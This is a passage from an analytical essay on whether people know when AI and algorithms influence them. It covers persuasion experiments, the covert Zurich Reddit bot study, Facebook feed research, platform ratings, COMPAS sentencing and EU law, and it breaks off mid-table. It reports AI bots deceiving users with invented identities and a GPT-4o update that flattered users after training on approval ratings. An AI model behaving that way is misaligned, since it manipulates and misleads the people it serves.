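A much larger study kept the source hidden. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, first released in June 2026 as *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. Some participants talked to recent AI systems, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and others to human persuaders, who included champion debaters. The AI systems moved political attitudes 4.6 points further than the debaters did on a 100-point scale. In a separate test, people who could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity gave about 15 pence more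 after talking to an AI than after talking to a professional fundraiser.

The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. They did not ask them to guess either, because most participants had several conversations and the question might have affected the later ones. The study therefore cannot show whether knowing would have protected anyone.

The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). False claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Readers could not have learned which claims to doubt from a label identifying a message as machine-written.

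Making the AI systems slower and their messages shorter did reduce their influence, without requiring people to be aware of it. The systems normally answered in under a second with about 294 words. When the researchers restricted them to human speed and messages of about 55 words, the systems became about four points less persuasive and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. A rule that slows a system down could protect people who never learn that the rule exists, though it would also slow down accurate and useful answers.

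### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Participants in these studies at least knew they were taking part in research, but the users of r/changemyview did not. On this Reddit forum, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and can give an award to anyone who changes their mind. According to Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, a team from the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments there from dozens of accounts between November 2024 and March 2025. The Decoder gives the total as 1,783 comments.

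The researchers did not tell users that they were part of an experiment or that a machine had written the comments. They also did not disclose that, in one version, the AI adapted its arguments to the characteristics of the person it was answering. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the bots posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers screened the comments for harmful or unethical content before posting them, and evidently approved these. iAfrica, a news site, adds that the researchers' instructions to the models included a fabricated premise and a suggestion to disregard ethical concerns.

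The team measured success by the awards. The personalised comments had the highest success rate, at 18 per cent. The Decoder says that users never noticed the bots. According to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*, the draft paper described the AI comments as three to six times more persuasive than human ones.

The moderators learned of the experiment after it had ended. They told users on 26 April 2025 and said the study broke the forum's rules, which ban automated accounts and undisclosed AI text. The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* quotes them as calling it "psychological manipulation". They also said it was unnecessary. According to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025), they pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using data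 from the same forum without experimenting on people who had not consented. The researchers replied that they had ethics approval and that the benefits outweighed the risks.

The university at first stood by its approval but said the principal investigator had received a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). A spokeswoman told The Washington Post (2025) that a faculty ethics committee had reviewed the project the year before, as research on whether AI could reduce political polarisation. The university then promised to investigate and to review how it assesses such studies, and announced that the researchers had voluntarily decided not to publish. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said the company was making formal legal demands.

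The paper remained an unpublished draft, so its figures warrant caution. The claim about human commenters is especially hard to assess because people choose which posts to answer and may have picked harder ones than the bots did. Withholding the results as a concession to the users also left other researchers with less to check.

Users who gave awards were in almost the opposite position to users of the writing assistant. They knew that the comment was meant to persuade them, knew which side it took, and said it had changed their minds. They were wrong only about who had written it. That mistake mattered a great deal when the comment relied on a life story. The strength of an argument about drug prices doesn't depend on who wrote it, but a claim to have survived an assault is evidence only if the writer survived one. An honest label would have removed the reason to believe such a comment.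 The null result for labels on policy arguments therefore doesn't apply to invented testimony, and Gallegos and colleagues say that a label might matter more for personal messages.

During the experiment, a user could ignore a comment or argue with it, like any other comment, but she could not refuse to take part, discount the invented stories or complain about them. After the announcement, she could reconsider an opinion that a bot had changed, and could complain to the moderators or the university. The moderators could press the university for an answer, and Reddit could close the accounts and threaten legal action. Disclosure let people challenge the influence, but it came too late for them to resist it, because the comments had already stopped. The challenge also depended largely on the moderators and Reddit, who could speak for thousands of users at once.

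### Four things a disclosure may say

People who call for disclosure of AI influence may have very different statements in mind, and experiments on AI-written text and advice have tested some of them.

| What people learn | Who tested it | Effect on the influence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A machine wrote this | Gallegos and colleagues; Glickman and Sharot | No reduction for policy messages; an increase in the face task |
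| It is meant to persuade you | None of these studies tested it separately | Unknown for AI text |
| It leans this way | Williams-Ceci and colleagues, by warning of bias | No reduction |
| It has already moved you | None of these studies | Unknown |

The first statement is the least informative because it applies equally to a spelling correction and a propaganda campaign. People who trust machines may also take it as a recommendation.

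Whether disclosing the system's purpose adds anything depends on the setting. Everyone on r/changemyview expects people to try to persuade them, but hardly anyone expects persuasion from a program that finishes sentences in an email, so a statement of purpose might surprise that program's users more. In the research on defaults, telling people what a default was for made little difference, but a choice about whipped cream is a poor guide to how people change their minds about the death penalty.

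The third is the information people need to correct for an influence, provided it includes the direction and preferably the size. "This assistant is biased" is vaguer than "this assistant was instructed to argue for abolishing the death penalty". An experiment comparing the two would show whether the warnings failed because they contained too little information.

The last is hard to say truthfully about a particular person, because nobody knows what she would have thought without the assistant. A program could partly help by asking for her opinion before she starts writing and showing it beside her opinion afterwards. The difference wouldn't prove that the assistant had changed her mind, since people also change their minds when they write alone. But she could decide whether she was happy with the change without relying on her memory of what she used to think. Jakesch and colleagues avoided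 asking for opinions first because people who have stated a view may feel committed to it. That commitment would be a nuisance in an experiment, but it might be a second safeguard for a user who wants to keep her own opinion. A good test would include a group that stated their opinions in advance and never saw them again, to separate the effect of asking from the effect of showing.

### When a warning changes nothing

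Suppose somebody reads an argument for importing cheaper medicines, with a label disclosing that a language model wrote it to persuade her. She checks the figures and agrees. The label didn't reduce the argument's influence on her, but it didn't fail, because she accepted that influence knowingly. It may also have prompted her to check the figures. Awareness may therefore be valuable even if it doesn't make people harder to persuade.

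A warning should help people tell good arguments from bad ones, and its average effect can hide whether it does. For example, if an accurate message and a misleading one each move readers by ten points, one warning might leave the accurate message at ten and cut the misleading one to two. Another might make readers suspicious of everything and cut both to six. The average is six in either case, although only the first warning helped people judge. A researcher who tested the first warning only on accurate messages would find no effect. Gallegos and colleagues came close to testing only accurate messages, because they corrected the errors in theirs.

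It would be just as hasty to conclude that people unaffected by a warning have knowingly accepted a good argument. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants couldn't tell true claims from false ones, and the writing assistant had more influence than the same kind of argument in plain text.

An experiment can avoid this ambiguity by using advice known to be wrong. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) chose difficult questions on which the AI's advice was wrong and gave them to 3,132 people, who could decline to answer any of them. People with access to the AI almost never declined. They were right about a third as often as people without it, and nearly twice as confident. It made no difference whether they had asked for the advice or it appeared unprompted.

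When the researchers rewarded correct answers and penalised wrong ones, people consulted the AI less, followed its advice less and admitted ignorance more often, though still far less often than people who had no AI. The incentives gave them no new information about the advice, so they could control part of their reliance on it once they had a reason to. Warnings may also have failed in the opinion studies because nobody there lost anything by being swayed. A warning might do more for someone about to vote or sign a contract than for someone finishing a paid survey.

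The studies are also short. Jakesch and colleagues' participants spent about six minutes on the task, and Gallegos and colleagues measured opinions straight after a single message. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI systems' effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. The effect of a single conversation mostly wears off, but many people use these systems every day, and in the face task the bias grew from round to round. Regular users might gradually adopt an assistant's opinions, or they might learn its habits and start to discount them, as people do with a familiar newspaper.

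The models have changed as well. GPT-3 often wrote clumsily, and the public knew much less about AI in 2022 than it does now. Newer systems can make dozens of claims in a conversation, which makes them more persuasive and gives people more to check. Familiarity may have made users more sceptical or more comfortable with AI. The old experiments can't show which, but researchers could find out cheaply by repeating Williams-Ceci and colleagues' warnings with a current model and people who have used AI for years.

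## What people know about systems in use

In the experiments on warnings and labels, researchers decided what to tell each participant. People who read a news feed or find work through a platform have to figure out for themselves what the system does, and their income or friendships may depend on how well they figure it out.

### Facebook users who thought they saw everything

An algorithm chose which of their friends' posts people saw in Facebook's News Feed. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 users in and around Champaign, Illinois, to find out whether they knew this. The researchers asked whether a story would appear in users' feeds if a friend shared it with all her friends. They also asked whether users had missed any posts they would have liked to see, and why.

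Twenty-five of the 40 participants, or 62.5 per cent, thought that every post appeared in their Facebook feed. If they missed one, they blamed themselves for scrolling too fast or not visiting often enough. People can't bluff as easily on this question as on whether they have heard of algorithms. But the percentage is a poor guide to Facebook users in general. The sample wasn't random, and just over half of the participants worked or studied at the University of Illinois. Even a random sample of 40 would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way.

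Only three of the 15 people who knew about the filter had learned of it from the news or from other people. Twelve had noticed that some friends appeared far more often than others, and seven had reasoned that there was too much material to show it all (some gave both explanations). Those who knew visited Facebook about 27 times a day on average, compared with seven times for those who didn't. All seven participants who managed a Facebook page or group knew about the filter, probably because Facebook showed them how many people each post had reached. Years of membership and number of friends made no noticeable difference. People seem to have learned about the filter by making comparisons, and hardly at all from exposure alone, though those who made comparisons may have been more curious to begin with.

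The researchers then showed each participant two columns, one with everything her friends had posted and one with what Facebook had shown her. Eleven of the people who hadn't known about the filter found they had been wrong about their friends. Seven had thought certain friends never posted, and a few had thought friends had left Facebook. One woman had taken a friend's silence to mean they weren't close, when the filter had hidden the friend's posts.

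The two columns showed her that Facebook's filtering had also influenced her. Most participants learned only that Facebook hid posts from them. The columns only compared two sets of posts, so participants couldn't tell from them whether years of filtering had changed what they liked to read.

Thirty participants answered a follow-up email two to six months later, and 21 said they had started trying to influence what they saw. Thirteen had used the feed's settings for the first time, mostly to sort posts by date. Ten had changed how they dealt with friends, for example by "liking" a post so that more from the same person would appear. One had left Facebook because she felt it had lied to her. Most were at least as satisfied with the feed as before.

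This is only weak evidence that learning of the influence led people to resist it. People who had known about the filter all along reported much the same changes as people who had just found out. If learning that the filter existed had made the difference, those who had just found out should have changed more. Seeing exactly which friends were missing may have mattered more. The email may also have prompted some of the answers, since it gave "liking" more posts and sorting by date as examples of things people might have changed. Eslami and colleagues had no control group and relied on self-reports, and they recommend a controlled experiment.

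We also don't know whether the changes worked. *First I “like” it, then I hide it* interviewed 40 Facebook users and found ten "folk theories" of how the feed worked. Users who act on a mistaken theory may feel they have gained control when they haven't.

### What surveys of awareness measure

Grant (2021), in *To Be or Not to Be Algorithm Aware*, recounts how Anne-Britt Gran, Peter Booth and Taina Bucher used national surveys in Norway to ask whether differences in awareness of algorithms amount to a new digital divide. They found that awareness differed clearly between demographic groups. In a later chapter on their surveys of 2016 and 2018, *Kjennskap til algoritmer*, Gran, Booth and Bucher (2021) divide internet users into the unaware, the uncertain, the affirmative, the neutral, the sceptical and the critical. The last four groups all know about algorithms but differ in how they feel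 about them. A person who does nothing about her feed may therefore not know that an algorithm shapes it, or may know and approve.

In more recent surveys, most people say they know that algorithms tailor what they see online. *Adults' media use and attitudes report 2025*, from the British communications regulator Ofcom, found that 85 per cent of internet users claimed to be aware of this, up from 81 per cent in 2023. The figure was about 90 per cent for people aged 35 to 44 and 78 per cent for those over 65.

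The Illinois participants had to apply their knowledge to an example, while Ofcom's respondents only had to say that they had it, so the rise from 37.5 per cent in Illinois to these numbers doesn't show that awareness has more than doubled. Ofcom also tested whether people who used search engines could pick out the sponsored links in a page of results. Only 51 per cent could, and the age difference was reversed, with 59 per cent of over-65s succeeding and 37 per cent of 16- to 24-year-olds. Recognising an advertisement is a different skill from knowing about recommendation algorithms, so the two results don't conflict. But they make it risky to assume that the people who say they know most are the best at spotting influence in practice.

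Ofcom's 2026 edition has a similar gap. Price (2026), writing for a publishers' trade association, reports that 89 per cent of people knew that companies collect their data, but 31 per cent could identify how. *Managing Algorithms*, an article from IAMCR, an international association of media researchers, cites a more specific finding from a January 2019 American survey by the Pew Research Center, in which 74 per cent of respondents didn't know that Facebook kept a list of their advertising preferences.

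Education seems to matter as well. The news site Reporterzy.info describes a study of 1,213 people that scored their knowledge of personalisation from 0 to 1. Men aged 35 to 44 with higher education scored 0.81, and people with vocational education about 0.67. But the score combined what people understood with how much influence they felt they had over what they saw, so people who overestimated their influence would score higher.

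Hardly any of these questions measure whether people know they are being influenced. A person can know that an algorithm picks her videos because it predicts she will like them, and still think it only serves tastes she already has. The survey that comes closest to measuring this awareness is the Lisbon Council's *Attitudes Towards Social Media Algorithms* (2025). Of the 12- to 17-year-olds it surveyed in Belgium, Italy, Poland, Portugal and Spain, 57 per cent said that algorithms made them spend more time online than they intended.

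| Survey | Result | What the answers concern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ofcom, 2025 | 85% say they are aware of algorithms | That such systems exist |
| Eslami and colleagues, 2015 | 37.5% expect their own feed to leave posts out | That a system is at work on them |
| Pew, 2019 | 74% don't know of Facebook's list of their preferences | What the system has recorded about them |
| Lisbon Council, 2025 | 57% say algorithms keep them online longer than they intend | That the system changes them |

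Even the teenagers' answers are beliefs, not measurements. A boy who spends three hours a day on videos can't observe how long he would have spent on an unsorted feed, and he has probably heard adults blame the algorithm many times. He may be right, but to find out, a platform would have to give randomly chosen users a feed that doesn't respond to what they watch, and compare their hours with other users'. The survey asked about time, which people can at least see on a clock. A question about whether the feed had changed their opinions would be much harder to answer.

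In the same survey, 68 per cent wanted more control over what appeared in their feeds. Apparently, then, many people who believe that algorithms influence them don't feel that this belief has given them control.

Instagram and LinkedIn have begun to add notices about why they recommend certain posts, according to *Exploring social media users' experiences with algorithmic transparency cues* (Oeldorf-Hirsch, Romann and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 515 American users about the notices. A notice might tell a user that she is seeing a post because she liked a similar one. This explains how the system used her past behaviour, but not how the post and others like it will affect her future behaviour.

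### Knowing more and doing less

*When knowing more means doing less* (Chung, 2025) uses a survey of 348 Americans aged 18 to 25 to examine whether people who understand their feeds use them more critically. According to *Trapped by what they know*, Briefly's summary of Chung's article about the study, respondents who knew more about algorithms were more aware that feeds can amplify false stories and narrow what people see, but they were less likely to correct misinformation or look for other points of view. The summary's title calls this "algorithmic cynicism".

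Cynicism is a plausible explanation, similar to the reaction of the borrower who gives up after learning that she will probably default. But the survey measured everything at once, so people who already distrusted social media may have become more interested in how it works. Several of the Facebook users in Illinois also believed that comments help a post reach more people, which is a good reason not to reply to a false story, even to correct it. Chung's result may therefore partly reflect people using what they know, rather than cynicism.

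The sample also limits what the result can show about young Americans in general. Chung used quotas instead of random sampling, and the typical respondent had a four-year degree, while the typical American of that age has only some college education. For political content, *Scroll. Like. Divide. The filter bubble effect on electoral perceptions* notes that there is little evidence on whether knowing about a filter makes people less receptive to what it shows them.

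### Freelancers and an unexplained rating

Workers have a stronger motive than readers to understand the systems that evaluate them. For *The Invisible Cage*, Rahman (2021) spent more than three years studying a large online platform where clients hire freelancers such as software engineers, designers and data analysts. He interviewed people, collected documents and registered as a user.

Freelancers could easily game the platform's original rating system, and nearly all of them had close to five stars. Neither clients nor the algorithms that matched freelancers with jobs could tell them apart. The platform therefore introduced a new rating algorithm and kept its criteria secret. The new rating affected which freelancers clients would see, so a freelancer whose rating fell might get fewer jobs and thus fewer chances to show that the rating was wrong.

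Unlike many Facebook users, these workers knew that the algorithm existed. They could also see their scores, and they knew that the scores affected their income. They lacked only the knowledge in the fifth row of the scale in the first section, which is how the system worked and how much effect it had. Even the most successful workers couldn't explain their scores. Rahman reports that when workers finished a project, some saw their ratings rise, some saw them fall although nothing seemed to have gone wrong, and others saw no change. Workers who thought they had worked out the rule found that it had changed or that it seemed to work differently for somebody else.

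Comparing experiences showed Carmita Wood and the women at Cornell that they had a common problem. It helped the freelancers less because they already knew this and needed the solution. Rahman's dissertation, *Invisible cages*, calls their behaviour "superstitious reactivity", since they could never verify whether anything they did had affected their success.

Some freelancers experimented with different project types or contract lengths. Others tried to protect their scores by turning down new clients or working with existing ones off the platform. Rahman found both responses among freelancers with high and low scores. Their response depended more on how much of their income came from the platform and whether their score had ever dropped.

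Freelancers who relied on the platform and had seen their scores fall tried to persuade clients to deal with them privately. This was resistance in the full sense, and it didn't require them to understand the algorithm, because jobs arranged by email didn't count toward the rating. It also deprived the platform of its fee, and the platform could suspend anyone it caught. Freelancers who relied on it less looked for work through other channels, but found that no other platform offered the same access to clients. Neither group could appeal a rating or ask how the algorithm had arrived at it.

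The best evidence that secrecy took away the workers' power to resist is the change of rating system. On the same platform, people had been able to push up their ratings under the old rules and mostly couldn't under the new ones. But the new algorithm may also have used information that was harder to fake, in which case publishing the criteria would have helped less than the workers imagined. Rahman could not settle this, because he had no more access to the formula than they did. The differences between workers are even weaker evidence, because people who depend on one platform may also have less experience or fewer contacts, and either could explain why they acted differently. The platform could have largely settled whether secrecy was responsible by explaining the criteria to a randomly chosen group of freelancers and watching what happened to their ratings.

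The freelancers also had problems besides secrecy. In *Invisible cages*, Rahman says they had unwittingly given the platform permission to use such algorithms when they accepted its terms of service. In his later book, *Inside the Invisible Cage* (2024), he stresses that companies can change the rules without notice, explanation or recourse. A freelancer who learned today's criteria could not be sure they would apply to her next project.

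Other researchers are less pessimistic. *Algorithms and their Affordances* (Bellesia, 2023) cites studies suggesting that online workers keep some freedom to act even when they can't see how a platform calculates their scores. The two views are compatible, since the freelancers who took their clients elsewhere also had some freedom, though they risked losing their accounts by using it.

### Drivers who could see the result

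Ride-hailing drivers have sometimes manipulated a pricing algorithm without knowing its formula. In 2019 the Washington television station WJLA reported that Uber and Lyft drivers waiting at Reagan National Airport were switching off their apps at the same time for a minute or two. The companies' software registered a shortage of drivers and raised fares. Once fares were high enough, the drivers switched the apps back on and took passengers.

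The drivers needed to know only that fares rise when fewer drivers are available. As in the models of collective action, they didn't need the formula, but they did need many drivers to take part, because one driver who went offline would only have lost his place in the queue. Unlike the freelancers, they were waiting in the same place, so they could agree on when to go offline, and they saw the new fare within minutes. A freelancer who takes on a longer contract may wait months for a new score, and by then many other things could have changed it.

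The report relies on what drivers showed and told journalists, so it doesn't establish how much of each fare increase the drivers caused. Airport fares may rise anyway when several flights land together. The report shows that a group can act on partial knowledge, but passengers paid the higher fares and the drivers gained no say in how the companies set them. Some workers have sought that kind of say. Rahman mentions cooperatives in which workers control the platform, so they can change a rating rule instead of guessing at it.

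### What users and builders check

A hospital or a technology company can find out much more about its systems than a driver in a car park can, but it may not do so. In a 2023 survey of American hospitals, which Nong and colleagues published in *Health Affairs* in 2025, about two-thirds used predictive models. Of those, 61 per cent had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44 per cent had checked a model for bias.

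These checks are sensible, but neither is designed to detect performativity, and a model whose predictions fulfil themselves can pass a test of accuracy. Some of the hospitals may have looked for such effects in other ways that the two percentages don't cover. The figures are also self-reported, and "checked" could mean anything from a careful study to a brief, informal review.

Technology companies are in a better position because they can vary what their users see and measure the difference. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports a notorious example, a week-long Facebook experiment on 689,003 people in January 2012. For some people, the News Feed left out a share of their friends' posts that contained positive words, and for others, a share of those that contained negative words. For control groups,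 it left out a similar proportion of posts at random.

When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points, or about one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. When they saw fewer negative posts, negative words fell by 0.07 points and positive words rose by 0.06. Kramer and colleagues concluded that emotions had spread to people "without their awareness". People were probably unaware, since a change of one word in a thousand is hard to notice, but the researchers didn't ask them. They also measured word use rather than feelings, and a user whose friends seem glum may write less cheerfully to be tactful.

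Facebook could detect an effect that no affected user could see, because it could compare hundreds of thousands of feeds and each user saw only their own. Users could object only after the paper came out, more than two years after the experiment. The journal's editor, Verma, then wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook might not have fully respected the principles of informed consent and letting people opt out. The researchers had counted users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as consent. As a private company, Facebook did not have to follow the federal rules for research on people. Like the critics of the Zurich experiment on Reddit a decade later, Verma objected to the lack of consent, which did not depend on the size of the effect.

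### The flattering update to ChatGPT

In April 2025 OpenAI also tested a system on its users, but it measured whether they liked the system, not how it affected them. On 24 April it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said 500 million people were using each week. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later.

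*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives OpenAI's explanation. During part of its training, a model writes responses to prompts, and several reward signals score them. Training then makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

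A thumbs-up is meant to indicate a good answer and often does, but a model can also get one by telling the user that her question was brilliant. King and Mertens would call this interpretive sensitivity, because the flattery raises the user's opinion of the answer without making the answer better.

OpenAI's tests before the release had the same weakness. The company gave the update to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their preferences and how much they used it. The users seemed to like it, but the model had been trained partly to win approval, so this was poor evidence that it gave better advice. The automated tests also looked good, but none of those OpenAI used to decide on a release measured flattery.

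OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time, the company's published guidelines for the model discouraged it, and some of its researchers were working on emotional reliance. Some of the experts who tried the update before release said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable figures than to these impressions, and later called this the wrong decision. The case suggests that it isn't enough for builders to be aware of an influence, since some people at OpenAI were aware of this one but had not measured it, and their concerns could not stop the release.

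OpenAI finished the release on a Friday and watched over the weekend how people used the new model and what they said about it. By Sunday it could see that something had gone wrong. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a newsletter report, says users had complained that the model was obsequious.

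Users thus helped reveal a problem that the tests had missed. OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and hadn't announced it in advance. Users noticed it because the flattery was crude and many of them remembered how the model had behaved a week earlier. The people who used Jakesch and colleagues' writing assistant had neither of these clues.

OpenAI promised to test for flattery before future releases, to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the figures look good, and to describe the known limitations of updates. These are improvements, but testing a model's answers for flattery doesn't show whether people who talk to the model for months become more certain of bad ideas or less willing to ask anyone else. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully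 accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Measuring such changes would require following users for much longer than a pre-release test usually lasts.

All of this comes from OpenAI's own account, written within days of the event, and outsiders can't check how much each change contributed. We also can't tell from one incident how often something similar happens unnoticed. For example, an update that made ChatGPT only a little more flattering might have received just as many thumbs-up and no complaints.

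## What the law requires people to be told

OpenAI decided for itself what to tell users about its flattering update, and the platform Rahman studied decided what to tell freelancers about their ratings. Courts and legislators have made some of these decisions for companies. Most of their rules require telling people that a system is in use, that it played a part in their case, or how it reached its output. Very few require telling them how the system changes what it predicts.

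### A defendant who could see his score

Eric Loomis knew that a Wisconsin court had a risk assessment of him and knew his scores, but not how the tool had calculated them.

Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two less serious charges, fleeing from an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report the judge read before sentencing included Loomis's COMPAS scores, which were high on all three of the tool's scales. It also included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The judge still cited the scores, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, when he ruled out probation. Loomis got six years in prison, followed by five under supervision.

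Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, partly because Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, treated its method as a trade secret and he couldn't check whether the scores were accurate. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin turned him down in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). It pointed out that he had the same report as the judge, with a list of 21 questions and answers about his record, such as his 12 previous arrests, and could have corrected any mistakes in the list. He could also have argued that other facts about him showed the scores were wrong.

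The court held that judges may consider COMPAS scores within limits. They may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe to make the sentence. They also may not treat a score as the deciding factor in judging whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision. They must explain what other factors independently support the sentence.

In addition, any report containing the scores must warn judges that:

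- the company has kept the weighting of the factors secret
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals
- some studies have raised questions about whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk
- nobody had yet validated it on people in Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring
- its makers intended it for the corrections department, not for sentencing

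These cautions do not include a warning to judges that the sentence itself may change the risk. The court was aware of this possibility and began its opinion by reporting the American Bar Association's concern that low-risk offenders may become more likely to reoffend if they are placed with higher-risk ones. The bar association took this as a reason to use risk assessment, since a good tool could keep low-risk people out of prison. But the same effect can make a wrong score come true, as it did for Terrell.

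Loomis knew his score, so he could have objected if the report had listed 12 arrests when there were only two. But he could not argue that the tool gave arrests too much weight, because he didn't know what weight it gave them.

With access to the formula, he could have made that argument, but he couldn't have learned whether prison would make him more dangerous, because the formula only turns answers about a defendant into a score. To find out what happens after the judge reads the score, he would have needed what Khosrowi and van Basshuysen call explainability-in-context, including evidence about the effects of different sentences.

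The judges were not much better informed. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's "lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem". The judges had repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how the tool worked and got few answers. Northpointe offered to file a brief on its history and accuracy, and the court refused without giving a reason. A forum can hardly give a complaint the proper hearing that Pettit requires if its members don't understand what the complaint is about.

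### The sentence he would have received otherwise

The trial judge denied that the scores had affected the sentence, saying it would have been "exactly the same" if the report had never mentioned COMPAS. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen reply that he should have asked instead what sentence he would have imposed if the scores had been different.

The two comparisons can give different answers. Suppose a judge would grant a defendant probation after seeing a low score, but would imprison him after seeing a high score or no score. A high score then changes the outcome compared with a low score, but not compared with no score. If the tool gives a high score by mistake when the correct score is low, the defendant goes to prison because of that mistake.

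This objection to the judge's answer is good on the question of accuracy but weaker on Loomis's broader claim that courts should never consider COMPAS at sentencing. If he was right about that, the alternative was a hearing with no score, which is what the judge described. Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if it had not mentioned COMPAS.

On either comparison, the only evidence was the judge's own account. He may have been right, but people often misjudge what has influenced them, as Glickman and Sharot found in their experiment with moving dots. He was also defending a sentence he had already passed. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack added that judges may "consider" a score but not "rely" on it, but that distinction also depends on facts about a judge's thinking that nobody could check. Researchers could learn more by giving many judges the same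 case file with randomly assigned scores and comparing the sentences. That would show how much scores affect sentences in general, though not whether a score affected Loomis's.

### Explaining a credit score in Europe

European law gives people more rights. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Such decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. If the basis is a contract or consent, she can ask for a human to intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision. The organisation responsible must tell her that it makes such decisions, give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", and explain the significance and "envisaged consequences" for her.

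For years it was unclear who owed a borrower this information when one company calculated the score and another used it. After a lender refused a German woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, how it had arrived at her score. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it was calculated, but kept the weightings secret and said that its customers made the decisions. The scoring company and the lender gave much the same replies to the borrower who had defaulted.

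The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) rejected SCHUFA's position in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the court noted that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If the court had treated the score as only preparation for a decision, companies could have avoided the rules by dividing the work between them.

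A&O Shearman's *CJEU rules that a credit score constitutes automated decision-making under the GDPR* adds that the court read the rule as a prohibition in principle, so an infringement doesn't depend on the person invoking their right. This matters for people who don't know they've been scored, because a regulator can act without waiting for them to complain.

The ruling has limits. A borrower can't easily tell whether her lender draws strongly on a score or treats it as one factor among many. The German case was also about a refusal, so someone who got her loan but pays $40 a month more would have to show that the higher price affects her just as significantly.

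*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned what a company must explain about an automated assessment. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment found her not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also gave her information suggesting that her credit standing was very good. An Austrian court found this explanation inadequate in October 2019, but the city authority responsible for enforcing the decision refused to do so, and Dun & Bradstreet told her nothing more.

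In the enforcement dispute, a court-appointed expert thought that CK should get the formula, the value the company had assigned her for each factor, and a list of other people's scores to check them against. The CJEU instead held that she has a right to an explanation, in a form she can understand, of the procedure and principles the company actually applied. A complex formula or a description of every step of the process would not satisfy that right. It might be enough to tell her to what extent different data about her would have changed the result.

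The court said people need the explanation so that they can contest the decision. It also struck down an Austrian rule that generally excluded access where it would reveal a trade secret. A company that claims secrecy must show the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Loomis had no such procedure. But the ruling came more than five years after the first court had sided with CK in a dispute about €10 a month.

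An explanation of this kind would show our borrower how her data affect her score. She might learn, for example, that with one fewer missed payment she would have been in the low-risk group. She could then correct an error or try to improve her record. But she would not learn how the score itself affects her chance of default.

The words "envisaged consequences" might require more. The CJEU mentioned them only as context, because the Austrian court hadn't asked about them. Guidelines issued by European data protection authorities in 2018 illustrate the phrase with a car insurer that monitors how its customers drive. The insurer explains that dangerous driving may lead to higher premiums and shows customers how to bring them down. The consequence in this example is the price, and the guidelines don't cover whether the price might change how people drive.

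A lender that knows its high rates cause defaults envisages that consequence, so a court could reasonably require it to tell borrowers. But under this reading, a lender that has never looked for the effect does not envisage it and would have nothing to disclose.

### Which parts of the AI Act apply

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the systems themselves. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including those used in credit assessment, employment, education and the courts. In July 2026 the EU postponed many of these duties through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the AI Omnibus, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. In December 2026 the provisions most relevant to awareness will be as follows.

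| Provision | What it requires | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Article 5 | No subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that cause significant harm | In force since February 2025 |
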